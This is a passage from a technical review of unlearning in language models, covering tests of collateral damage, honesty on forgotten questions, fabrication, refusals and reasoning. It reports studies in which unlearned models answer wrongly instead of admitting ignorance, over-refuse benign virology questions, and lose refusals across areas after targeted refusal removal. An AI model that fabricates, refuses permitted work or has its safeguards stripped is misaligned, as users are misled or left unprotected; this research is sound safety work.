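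Even the 600 searched questions in the first revised retain set remained poorly protected. Their average score rose only from 1.1 to 2.2 out of 10. Ko and colleagues kept the retain set at 817 examples throughout and removed 700 of the original examples to make room for new questions, so each round lost some protection while adding some. A larger retain set might have worked better. A developer who adopts this approach should add the failures to the existing replay data rather than replace it.

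### Choosing an answer and writing one

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared twelve methods on multiple-choice and written-answer tests. They removed hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using WikiText as the retain set. The multiple-choice tests were MMLU, MathQA (mathematical word problems) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The written-answer tests were GSM8K and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions about its output.

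They found that NPO and similar methods kept about as much multiple-choice ability overall as RMU and its relatives. But the NPO group did much worse on written answers. They repeated the comparison between NPO and RMU on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, with these results in per cent:

| Method | WMDP | MMLU | MathQA | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 36 | 72 | 51 | 0 | 14 |
| RMU | 32 | 76 | 53 | 90 | 45 |

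The two models differ by 4 points on MMLU and by 90 on GSM8K. One of them scored 51% on MathQA but wrote no correct solutions on GSM8K. MathQA and GSM8K both consist of mathematical problems, so dilution can't explain the discrepancy.

The logits help explain the difference. On a hazardous question, NPO had pushed the logits of all four answer letters down to similarly low values, far below those of the malformed tokens the model wrote. RMU kept the letters' logits closer to their original values but changed their ranking.

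MMLU sometimes shows this damage clearly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, scored 46% on it after NPO and 60% after RMU. MMLU can also understate how well a method preserves general capability. A version of DPO that trains the model to prefer refusals on the forgotten subject had no clear advantage over the NPO group on MMLU, but its scores on GSM8K and IFEval stayed close to the original model's.

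A model that writes gibberish can't state a hazardous fact, so it can also seem to have forgotten more than it has. Fan and colleagues found that the share of written answers to WMDP questions that implied the correct answer fell from 70% in the original model to 16% after RMU and 2% after NPO. Part of NPO's apparent advantage may come from general damage. A comparison of methods at equal forgetting should therefore measure forgetting with both multiple-choice and written answers, and check that the model still writes sensibly about other subjects.

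### Perplexity and the probabilities of ordinary words

Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, depends on the probability the model gives every token in a text. In *Forgetting-MarI*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an old and small model, on a Harry Potter book and then used gradient ascent to remove part of the book. MMLU rose from 23% to 25%, the best score of any method they compared, but perplexity per word on WikiText rose from 31 to about $2\times10^{43}$.

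The MMLU score looks good only in comparison with the other methods. A benchmark can reveal damage only if the original model scores well above chance on it, and GPT-2 Large already scored at chance level on MMLU before unlearning. Its ARC-Easy score fell from 46% to 24%.

A better example is the same paper's experiment with successive requests, in which Xu and colleagues used gradient ascent with a KL term on retain data to remove sentences about Hermione, Snape and Ron in turn.

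| After removing | ARC-Easy | WikiText perplexity per word | Next-token accuracy on another Harry Potter book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermione | 46.1% | 33.7 | 33.5% |
| Snape | 46.2% | 50.0 | 34.2% |
| Ron | 44.6% | $3.4\times10^{10}$ | 28.9% |

Here ARC-Easy accuracy was well above chance and stayed almost level while perplexity rose sharply. But perplexity can exaggerate the damage, because a minority of tokens with near-zero probabilities can dominate the average loss. Next-token accuracy fell by only about five points in the last step, which suggests that the model still predicted most of the text much as before. A developer should check both perplexity and next-token accuracy, and the median loss as well as the mean.

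*PreUnlearn* compares perplexity with multiple-choice accuracy on the same material. After gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, perplexity on passages from distant subjects rose to 2.31 times its original value, while accuracy on questions written from such passages fell from 59.0% to 56.2%. On the forget passages, perplexity rose almost fivefold and accuracy fell by 9.3 points. Part of the gap between the two measures is expected, since a model can become worse at predicting an author's exact wording without losing the facts. The accuracy figures cover only one model and one method.

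Changes in the probabilities of individual words can reveal more about the cause. In *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) used NPO to remove 10% of the TOFU authors. They found tokens (words or parts of words) from the forget set in unrelated WikiText passages, and compared their probabilities with those from a model that had never seen the forgotten authors. The average probability was 0.12 lower after NPO, and the probabilities of a considerable number of tokens had fallen from nearly 1 to 0.

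Unlearning that a particular man is a carpenter shouldn't make the word "carpenter" unlikely everywhere, but a loss that lowers the probability of the forgotten words can have this effect. Scholten and colleagues propose a method that uses retain data and also trains on the model's own answers to the forget questions, choosing those that differ most from its original answer. After this training, the model's probabilities on WikiText showed an average shift of about zero relative to a model trained without the forgotten authors. A developer without retain data can make the same comparison against the original model.

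### Using facts supplied in the prompt

Models often answer from a document in the prompt, so someone who has removed a fact from the weights may still want the model to use it when a user supplies it, such as when a person asks for help with their own records. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) call this ability contextual utility in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*. They used six methods to remove knowledge of 5% of the TOFU authors, then asked about those authors with the correct answer in the prompt.

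On Gemma-2B-IT, a small model from Google, contextual utility fell by 15.5% to 100%, depending on the method. On Qwen3-8B, it fell by 13.4% to 100% with every method except UNDIAL, which reduced it only slightly. These figures cover only the forgotten facts, so they don't show that the models had lost the ability to read documents on other subjects.

The table gives results on Gemma-2B-IT for the three methods with the best balance of forgetting and utility. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1. The last column is TOFU's utility score, which covers material outside the forget set.

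| Method | Without the fact in the prompt | With the fact in the prompt | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| NPO with context term | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| RMU with context term | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| UNDIAL with context term | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.55 |

RMU is the best of the three unmodified methods by the usual measures, with complete forgetting and the highest utility. Yet the resulting model could not use the supplied facts at all. In one test, the prompt gave an author's full name, and the model responded with strings of unrelated words.

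The remedy is a context term, a KL penalty on prompts that contain both the question and the forgotten fact. It needs only the forget set and the original model, so a forget-only method could include it. The term slightly weakened forgetting for NPO and caused a small loss of utility for RMU. Peng and colleagues also tried longer prompts with irrelevant or conflicting information. All the models did worse on these, but those trained with the context term still did much better than those trained without it.

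This test suits private or copyrighted material. If the removed material is instructions for a weapon, a developer may prefer a model that can't work with the supplied text, so the result would have to be read the opposite way.

### Testing the boundary of the forgotten subject

SUITE, a dataset and test introduced in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, measures damage at graded distances from the target. It lists 25 facts to forget for each of four subjects: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. It tests each fact with direct questions, reversed questions and questions that require an extra step of reasoning, and counts the fact as forgotten only if none of the answers reveal it.

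The questions about retained knowledge try to locate the boundary from several directions. For the Challenger disaster, they include:

- other facts about the shuttle Challenger, such as the year of its first flight;
- subjects at up to 15 further levels of distance, from the Columbia disaster to unrelated accidents and space missions;
- questions with the same form, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres;
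- questions that share a word, such as the depth of the Challenger Deep in the ocean;
- general knowledge.

The next table shows how unlearning the four subjects one after another affected the percentage of questions Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered correctly. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on retain data, and JensUn++ is the paper's method. All the methods used SUITE's retain questions for training.

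| Method | MMLU | Nearest facts | Levels 1–10 | Levels 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.0 | 44.0 | 42.5 | 57.2 |
| GradDiff | 57.2 | 17.3 | 37.2 | 47.0 |
| NPO | 58.2 | 24.0 | 30.9 | 45.4 |
| JensUn++ | 57.8 | 38.7 | 40.1 | 54.6 |

After NPO, the model scored 0.2 points higher on MMLU but lost almost half of its correct answers about the nearest facts and 12 points on the most distant levels. These questions, unlike MMLU's, require written answers, so the gap probably reflects the format of the test as well as the subject.

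SUITE measures damage directly, so its accuracy depends on the judge model and the number of questions. The scores for the nearest facts are all consistent with 75 questions, in which case NPO's loss would be 15 answers. A sample of that size is enough to establish a large effect, but not to rank methods whose scores differ by only a few points.

Testing a model on topics at different distances from the removed knowledge requires none of the original training data. Gemini 3 Pro generated the topics at each distance, and people checked them. A developer could do the same for a new target, or ask the original model which subjects are closest to it. Choosing topics is practical when the target is one disaster or one person, but much harder for a field such as virology, where experts may disagree about which facts to remove and which to keep.

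Questions of this kind are also useful for training. On the Challenger disaster, GradDiff's average retained accuracy was 23.8% after training on a simpler dataset with only direct forget questions and topic-based retain questions. With SUITE's training questions, it was 45.2%, and the model also forgot more. RMU forgot almost nothing under the strictest measure with either dataset. After training on the simpler dataset, the RMU model treated every capitalised "Challenger" as a trigger but ignored lower-case "challenger". Test questions that share words with the target can quickly expose such a shortcut.

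### Predicting damage before unlearning

*PreUnlearn* also offers a way to estimate which knowledge is at risk before changing the model. It predicts the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\log(\text{perplexity after}/\text{perplexity before})\text{ on the test text}}{\log(\text{perplexity after}/\text{perplexity before})\text{ on the forget text}}$$

A $\rho$ near 0 means that the model's predictions on the test text were almost unaffected, and a $\rho$ of 1 means that they worsened as much as its predictions on the forget text. The average perplexities from the multiple-choice comparison give a $\rho$ of about 0.5 for distant subjects and about 0.8 for passages on the same subject.

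The predictor uses 80 features of the two texts, such as the distance between their average embeddings, shared vocabulary and length. It doesn't need gradients or an unlearned model for the new request. For gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, three versions of the predictor explained 75% to 82% of the variation in $\rho$ when the researchers held out one subject at a time. On a final subject excluded from training and validation, the versions explained 57% to 71%.

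Those results are good enough for choosing which neighbouring subjects to test most thoroughly. However, the predictor must first be trained on completed unlearning runs, and the researchers used 90 forget sets for this. A company that expects many requests could do these runs on public text, but that much work makes little sense for one deletion. The predictor also only estimates perplexity on passages, so it can't be used to predict whether the model will lose arithmetic or the ability to follow instructions.

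### Comparing internal features

MNEME (2025), short for Model Diffing for Evaluating Mechanistic Effects, is a method for finding side effects that nobody thought to test for. It runs the original and modified models on general text, such as web pages and chat logs, and looks for internal features whose activity differs between the two. The texts that most strongly activate those features suggest which abilities the modification has affected. For instance, if unlearning biology changes the activity of a feature that responds to chemistry, that would be a reason to test the model on chemistry.

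MNEME needs the model's weights from before and after the modification and a large sample of general text, but no retain set and no access to the data used in the modification. It reportedly predicts side effects with up to 95% accuracy across five language models and three kinds of modification, including the removal of WMDP knowledge. Because 95% is the best result, accuracy on a new model may be lower. The method can also miss damage to a rare skill if the general text contains no examples of it. It is best used to choose further tests, in which the model's written answers can confirm or rule out a loss.

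### A test sequence without retain data

A developer with only the original model, the forget set and some public text can combine these tests. Nobody has evaluated the whole sequence, but each step addresses a failure found in the experiments above.

1. Before unlearning, write questions about subjects at several distances from the target. Add questions that share its wording or vocabulary, and tasks that exercise unrelated skills such as arithmetic and programming. Remove any question whose answer the forget set contains.
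2. Save the original model's answers and keep the questions that it answers well. Divide each group in two, and put one half aside for the final test.
3. During unlearning, measure perplexity and next-token accuracy on public text at every checkpoint. Also check the probabilities of words from the forget set when they appear in unrelated passages.
4. When a checkpoint reaches the forgetting target, have it write answers to the first half of the questions. Let a judge compare them with the original answers without knowing which model wrote which.
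5. Put documents in the prompt and ask about them. Use unrelated documents, and also the forgotten facts if users may legitimately supply them.
6. Search automatically for questions that the original model answers well and the new one answers badly. MNEME can suggest subjects for this search.
7. Prepare the model exactly as users will receive it, and repeat the main tests.
8. Run the final test once, on the questions put aside at the start. Report every group separately, with the worst result beside the average.

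The early steps take little enough compute to repeat at every checkpoint, and a large jump in perplexity can rule out a model before anyone pays for judges. The search takes a lot of compute, so it makes sense only for the few remaining candidates. Refusals, honesty and defensive knowledge need separate tests.

The search in step 6 also needs a control, because with enough attempts it will find some bad answers from almost any model. The developer can fine-tune a copy of the original model on harmless text for the same number of steps and run the same search on it. If the search finds failures in far fewer attempts in the unlearned model, unlearning is probably responsible. The number of attempts also gives a rough measure of how rare failures are, which the share of failures among selected questions can't provide.

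Step 7 matters because developers often store weights with fewer bits to save memory. In Fan and colleagues' tests on the MUSE books, compressing the RMU model to 4 bits lowered its retained knowledge score from 59.6 to 25.8. With NPO, the same compression raised the score for remaining target knowledge from 2.1 to 30.3. Compression to 8 bits changed the scores much less, and neither method showed a large effect on WMDP. A developer who tests only the full-precision model could therefore release a compressed model without noticing that it has lost general knowledge or regained the target knowledge.

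The number of questions in each group limits what the final test can establish. If the model answers all 100 randomly chosen questions well, its failure rate on questions of that kind is probably below 3%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.3% would take about 1,000 questions. For rare but serious failures, a targeted search is usually a better use of effort than a larger random sample.

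## Damage to safety-relevant skills

The tests in the previous section mostly measure whether a model still has its general knowledge and can still write. A developer who removes hazardous knowledge also needs the model to behave safely. It should decline harmful requests, recognise dangers, flag gaps in its knowledge and avoid making things up. It should also keep the harmless knowledge of biology and computer security that doctors and system administrators use.

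MMLU and TruthfulQA are poor tests of most of these skills.

| Skill | Suitable test | Would MMLU show its loss? | Would TruthfulQA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining harmful requests | Refusal rate on harmful requests and on harmless ones that look similar | No, it has no such requests | No |
| Admitting ignorance | Share of forgotten questions the model declines, including when asked twice | No, a guess never scores worse than declining | Not in its multiple-choice version |
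| Avoiding fabrication | HaluEval, which covers general questions | Only if the model also loses facts | Partly, for common misconceptions |
| Recognising hazards | Finding flaws in code or dangers in a plan | Hardly | No |
| Benign and defensive knowledge | Written questions on virology and computer security | Only in the scores for those subjects | No |

Most experiments on these skills used retain data, so their results may understate the harm from forget-only unlearning.

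### Admitting ignorance

When someone asks about a forgotten fact, the model can admit that it doesn't know, invent an answer or write gibberish. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) counts only the first as honest. This standard conflicts with the goal of matching a retrained model, which usually makes up a birthday for a TOFU author it never saw.

Gu and colleagues removed hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B with several methods, then asked the models about 1,200 WMDP questions without answer options. The original model declined 1.9% of them, and the model unlearned with RMU declined 1.4%. The keyword search that counted refusals wrongly flags about 2.3% of answers that aren't refusals, so both true rates could be close to zero. The original model could answer 65% of the questions in multiple-choice form, so it had little need to decline. RMU removed most of that knowledge, but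 the model still answered almost all the questions.

Multiple-choice questions can make a model look more honest than it is. Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option, always in last place. After unlearning with NPO, a second model (Qwen3-8B in the paper's text, Llama-3-8B in its table) chose this option 71.0% of the time. When they replaced "I don't know" with an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California, the model chose that sentence 71.1% of the time, so it was avoiding the first four options regardless of the fifth option's content.

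They repeated the test on Zephyr-7B with the extra option in a random position, so random guessing would select it 20% of the time. The table also gives MMLU scores and the number of general-knowledge questions each model answered correctly in its own words.

| Method | MMLU | Correct written answers | Chose "I don't know" | Chose the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.5% | 1,591 | 9.9% | 3.7% |
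| Refusal training | 57.5% | 1,502 | 22.4% | 19.6% |
| RMU | 57.5% | 1,597 | 18.3% | 15.5% |
| SimNPO | 49.5% | 1,332 | 20.8% | 19.9% |
| GradDiff | 42.6% | 53 | 19.7% | 17.9% |
| NPO | 43.7% | 53 | 19.2% | 17.7% |

The original model chose "I don't know" 6 points more often than the irrelevant sentence, which suggests that it had some ability to detect when it lacked the answer. Unlearning reduced this gap to 1 to 3 points. The NPO model still scored far above chance on MMLU, although it could write almost no correct answers.

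Training a model to refuse questions doesn't necessarily remove the knowledge needed to answer them. After refusal training, the second model declined 15.0% of hazardous questions, up from 5.9%, but its accuracy on the multiple-choice versions barely changed (71.1% to 70.7%). On Zephyr-7B, refusal training lowered a score for following instructions from 99.0% to 26.6%, while MMLU fell by only a point. The second model had no such loss.

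Gu and colleagues propose ReVa, which further trains a model after RMU has removed hazardous knowledge from it. They record the model's average internal state as it declines 20 unanswerable questions, then train it to enter a similar state when it reads hazardous text. The resulting model declined 61% of the hazardous questions, and maintained its refusal after a follow-up question on 45%. With ordinary refusal training after RMU, these figures were 63% and 26%. ReVa used WikiText as retain data and kept MMLU at 57.6%. Without RMU first, the model declined only 2.4% of the hazardous questions, so ReVa works only after another method has removed the knowledge.

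The follow-up question was "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?", and a "yes" counted as consistent. A model that tends to say yes to any question would therefore score well. In a longer test with paraphrased follow-up questions, the share of refusals fell from 64% in the first round to 25% in the fifth.

Honesty on other subjects changed less. One test checks whether the model copies the pattern in worked examples where the answer is always A. The score for resisting the pattern was 53.4 for the original model, 51.6 after RMU and 71.4 after ReVa. The higher score after ReVa suggests that teaching a model to admit ignorance may also make it harder to mislead.

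### Fabrication that spreads to other subjects

Some unlearning methods replace a fact with a false one, for instance by training the model on passages that give the wrong birthplace for a novelist. In *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes a model fabricate more in general. They used seven methods to remove knowledge of public figures in the RWKU benchmark from two open models. None of their stated training objectives includes a retain term, so this is one of the few direct tests of how forget-only unlearning affects a safety-relevant skill.

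They then used HaluEval, a collection of general questions with ChatGPT answers that people have labelled as sound or fabricated. Their score is the share of cases without a hallucination. The table compares methods that caused almost the same amount of forgetting. "False answers" is a version of DPO that trains the model to favour false passages about the person over what the original model wrote.

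| Model and method | Target knowledge | Retained knowledge | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 0.923 | 0.921 | 0.708 |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 0.351 | 0.731 | 0.662 |
| Llama-3-8B, false answers | 0.368 | 0.410 | 0.449 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.819 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal training | 0.298 | 0.574 | 0.764 |
| Mistral-7B, false answers | 0.300 | 0.371 | 0.335 |

At the same level of forgetting, training on false answers lowered the HaluEval score far more than the alternatives did. NPO and gradient ascent lowered it by only 2 to 5 points on either model, even without retain data.

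Part of the difference may be ordinary forgetting. Ye and colleagues define the spillover as a higher chance of answering unrelated questions wrongly, which doesn't distinguish inventing an answer from forgetting the right one. Training on false answers also destroyed much more retained knowledge. Their simplest method, which trains directly on false passages, allows a fairer comparison. On Mistral, it left about as much retained knowledge as gradient ascent and refusal training did, and its HaluEval score was 6 to 7 points lower than with either of those methods. That suggests a real tendency to fabricate, but a much smaller one than the table implies. The model trained this way had also forgotten far less of the target knowledge.

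Refusal training raised the score on Llama from 0.708 to 0.851, and a DPO version with refusals raised it to 0.918. Ye and colleagues suspect that these models refuse too much, since a model that declines a question can't fabricate an answer to it. Both methods lowered the score on Mistral.

The false passages also contradicted each other. One might place a novelist's birth in Beijing and another in London, and nearly half of the pairs produced opposing gradients. When Ye and colleagues wrote a consistent set, target knowledge fell from 0.488 to 0.376 with almost no change in retained knowledge. They don't report HaluEval scores for these runs, so the effects of consistent false passages may spread just as much as those of inconsistent ones. After training on the original false passages, they report 63.4% on MMLU and 51.0% on TruthfulQA. Without scores for the unmodified model, it is unclear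 whether either test would have detected the problem.

SHRED also trains a model towards false details, so its effect on fabrication elsewhere is worth testing.

### Refusals can weaken together or grow stronger

*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) studied how deliberately removing a model's refusals in one area affects its refusals in others. It measured seven areas, including computer security, bias, privacy, and medical and legal advice. Removing refusals in a general safety category weakened them in most of the other areas. In a version of Mistral-7B, the refusal rate fell from 67% to 10% for computer security and from 96.5% to 39.5% for bias, while the MMLU score fell by about one point. Removing security refusals had a narrower effect, mostly on the general safety category.

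The MMLU score stayed steady partly because Mushtaq and colleagues rejected versions that lost 3% or more on a sample of MMLU subjects. Still, a model can pass that check after losing most of its refusals. "Safety" is also a broad label that overlaps with the other areas, which may explain some of the spread. The areas whose internal representations were most similar to the target's tended to be damaged most, although the comparison covers only two targets.

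Only the loss outside the target area counts as collateral damage, since the loss within it was intended. The experiment also removed a behaviour rather than knowledge, so it is weak evidence that unlearning virology or a novel would make a model more willing to help with crimes.

Evidence from removing knowledge suggests the opposite. In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) ran a bounded form of gradient ascent on 800 passages about cyberattacks. The control version, which used no retain data, reduced the share of hazardous requests that Qwen3.5-4B complied with from 17.9% to 4.2%, although nothing in the training text taught it to refuse.

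Ronchetti argues that the model already gave refusals some probability, so it refused once the hazardous continuation became less likely. The SmolLM3-3B results fit this explanation, since that model complied with almost every hazardous request before a similar procedure, which produced no refusals. The Qwen control was also a mild intervention, lowering accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions by only 2 points, so it doesn't show how stronger unlearning would affect refusals.

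In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) tried to make models safer by applying unlearning to about a thousand harmful prompts and the models' reasoning about them. Their method raised the average share of safe responses on three tests from 51.7% to 84.0% in an 8-billion-parameter model and from 60.1% to 85.8% in a 14-billion-parameter model. Plain RMU reached 63.6% and 69.8%, respectively. These gains were the purpose of the training, and both methods used retain data. A nonsensical reply is also safe, so a higher safety rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model declines harmful requests clearly or still helps with harmless ones.

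### Benign biology and computer security

The same facts about a virus can help someone design a vaccine or a weapon, which makes it difficult to remove one use and keep the other. In the search for knowledge holes, for example, a model treated with RMU failed nearly half of the harmless questions near the target. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) measured this overlap using written answers from Qwen2.5-14B. The harmful questions came from WMDP's biology section and the benign ones from MMLU's virology section, which has 166 questions. An answer counted as actionable if any of three judge models found usable hazardous detail in it, even when the answer was wrong.

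| Method | Hazardous: correct | Hazardous: refused | Hazardous: actionable | Virology: correct | Virology: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.7% | 0.5% | 45.0% | 34.3% | 0% |
| RMU | 8.4% | 0.4% | 13.8% | 24.7% | 0% |
| NPO | 2.5% | 0% | 16.9% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Refusal training | 2.0% | 94.7% | 3.5% | 21.7% | 48.2% |
| Token inoculation | 5.3% | 87.9% | 6.9% | 29.5% | 30.1% |

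RMU reduced the model's correct virology answers by more than a quarter, but lowered its average multiple-choice score across biology, virology and non-scientific subjects only from 79.7% to 72.7%. After RMU or NPO, the model also answered hazardous questions incorrectly instead of declining them, the same behaviour Gu and colleagues found. Some of those incorrect answers still contained dangerous detail.

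Token inoculation, the proposed method, keeps the hazardous knowledge in the model. It places a special marker before hazardous sentences during further training, then teaches the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and refuse them when it is absent. Users never receive the marker. Token inoculation achieved the best balance in the experiment, but the model still refused almost a third of the benign virology questions. It answered only eight more of the 166 questions correctly than RMU did, based on one run of each method.

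Like O3, the method suits a company that serves the model itself, but it doesn't meet a legal duty to delete data because the knowledge stays in the weights. It also used over 7,000 retain examples, so it isn't a substitute for forget-only unlearning.

Ronchetti's method tries to protect benign security knowledge with a projection. It uses 2,076 harmless questions, each paired with a hazardous one on the same subject, and finds the main directions of the inputs that the harmless questions produce in late attention layers. It then blocks changes that would alter how these layers respond to those directions, as projection did for related art styles in the image experiments. In a sample of 100 harmless questions, 95% of the variation in these layers took up about 8% of the dimensions, which left most of them free for unlearning.

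The table gives scores before and after unlearning, in per cent. The first two columns show how often the model complied with requests.

| Model | Harmless requests | Hazardous requests | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100 → 100 | 22.5 → 3.9 | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100 → 100 | 30.6 → 23.3 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100 → 100 | 98.8 → 99.6 | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |
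| Granite-4.2-3B | 99.6 → 99.8 | 78.0 → 66.9 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |

The first column, which Ronchetti calls benign accuracy, records only whether the model complied with harmless requests, so a confident wrong answer counts as compliance. This measure can miss a large loss of capability. Granite lost 20 points on MMLU but complied with slightly more harmless requests than before. On Qwen, the control without the projection also caused no drop in compliance, so this measure gives no evidence that the projection protected anything.

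The Qwen result may still be useful to a developer who only wants fewer harmful answers, since the model refused many more hazardous requests without refusing harmless ones. But it could still recognise the correct answers to nearly all the hazardous questions it had known before, so the result isn't enough for a developer who needs the knowledge removed.

### Recognising a forgotten hazard

Barez and colleagues argue that removing dual-use knowledge can leave a model's own safety mechanisms unable to detect some dangers, because good safeguards need some of that knowledge. A model that has lost knowledge of a class of software vulnerability may fail to detect it in a user's code, or may write it into new code. It might also help with a dangerous request because it can't recognize the danger.

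This is an argument without an experiment behind it, but Lee and colleagues provide a partial test. They trained versions of their model in which between 30% and 100% of the hazardous answers taught under the marker were correct, and kept the refusal and retain data the same. They measured how selectively each version refused:

$$\text{selectivity} = 1-\frac{\text{refusal rate on benign questions}}{\text{refusal rate on hazardous questions}}$$

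The score for selective refusal is 0.75 for a model that refuses 80% of hazardous questions and 20% of benign ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both equally often. Across 24 runs, the versions that kept more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The correlation was 0.68 with longer written answers.

The results fit the argument, but they may have another cause. Lee and colleagues reduced the model's hazardous knowledge by teaching it wrong answers, which may also have confused its knowledge of ordinary biology and made its refusals less precise. Unlearning could have a different effect. Another limitation is that they measured refusals, and a model that refuses all the right questions could still miss a flaw in a program.

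A direct test would ask the original and unlearned models for a safety review of the same code with known flaws, or the same laboratory plans with known dangers. Some plans should be harmless, so that a model can't do well by warning about everything. A developer who has the original model can run this test without retain data. If hazard recognition falls along with dangerous knowledge at every level of forgetting, the developer will have to choose between preserving the first and removing the second, or leave the safety review to a separate model.

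### When unlearning stops a model from reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. Wang and colleagues found that conventional unlearning can remove a hazardous answer but leave useful information in those steps. After unlearning with RMU, 19.7% of an 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning traces on WMDP questions still contained relevant facts, ruled out wrong options or pointed to the right one.

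They therefore extended RMU to the model's reasoning traces. They split the hazardous text into segments, had the model reason about each one, and pushed its internal state towards random values during that reasoning. The table shows accuracy on AIME (competition mathematics), MATH-500 (mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (hard science questions).

| Version | Leaking traces | AIME | MATH-500 | GPQA | MMLU |
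|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72.5% | 33.3% | 86.0% | 38.9% | 53.0% |
| RMU | 19.7% | 26.0% | 86.4% | 36.0% | 46.0% |
| With trace suppression | 1.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 45.6% |
| With suppression and reasoning data | 1.0% | 33.3% | 84.2% | 40.4% | 46.4% |

Suppressing the traces eliminated the model's reasoning on all three tests, but MMLU was almost the same as after plain RMU. GPQA has four options per question, so random guesses would score about 25%. A score of zero suggests that the model no longer produced usable answers. It may have learned to forget reasoning in general, because every trace in this part of the training came from the forget set.

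The larger, 14-billion-parameter model still scored 26.2% on MATH-500, down from 93.8% originally. Its MMLU score again matched its score after plain RMU. Plain RMU had already lowered its MATH-500 score to 72.9%, so some of the damage came before the suppression.

All these runs included general retain data, but it did not prevent the collapse. In the *RA²* experiment, 25 Wikipedia passages were enough to preserve MMLU scores, but text without reasoning cannot be expected to preserve reasoning ability, however much of it is used. Adding worked mathematics solutions restored almost all of that ability, including on science questions.

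That remedy should also suit a developer without retain data, because the original model could write the worked solutions itself, as in synthetic replay.

### Protecting refusals without retain data

Mushtaq and colleagues tested whether replay can limit the loss of refusals. They added examples of refusals from the other areas, along with ordinary harmless requests. In the Mistral model, the refusal rate for security returned to its original level, but the rate for bias rose only from 39.5% to 56.5% (originally 96.5%). In a Qwen model, the rate for security rose from 13% to 55% (originally 93%) and the rate for bias from 62% to 70% (originally 100%). Retain data from the affected areas therefore helped considerably but didn't fully undo the damage. They didn't compare replay with anchoring or EWC.

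A developer who has only the model and the forget set can generate similar data by giving the original model harmful requests from many areas and replaying its refusals. Refusals are less likely than ordinary answers to reteach the target, since a short refusal contains almost no information about the subject. The replay set also needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, paired with the model's helpful answers. Without these, the model may learn to refuse too much, as happened after refusal training in the virology experiment.

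The same texts could supply the Fisher information for EWC or K-FAC, since web pages and encyclopaedias contain few refusals.

Ronchetti describes Safe LoRA as a way to preserve safeguards during ordinary fine-tuning. It needs no examples. It projects the weight changes onto the difference between a model's weights before and after safety training. Many developers of open models publish both versions, so an outsider can often compute this difference. The method wasn't designed for unlearning, though, and the projection might block the changes that forgetting requires.
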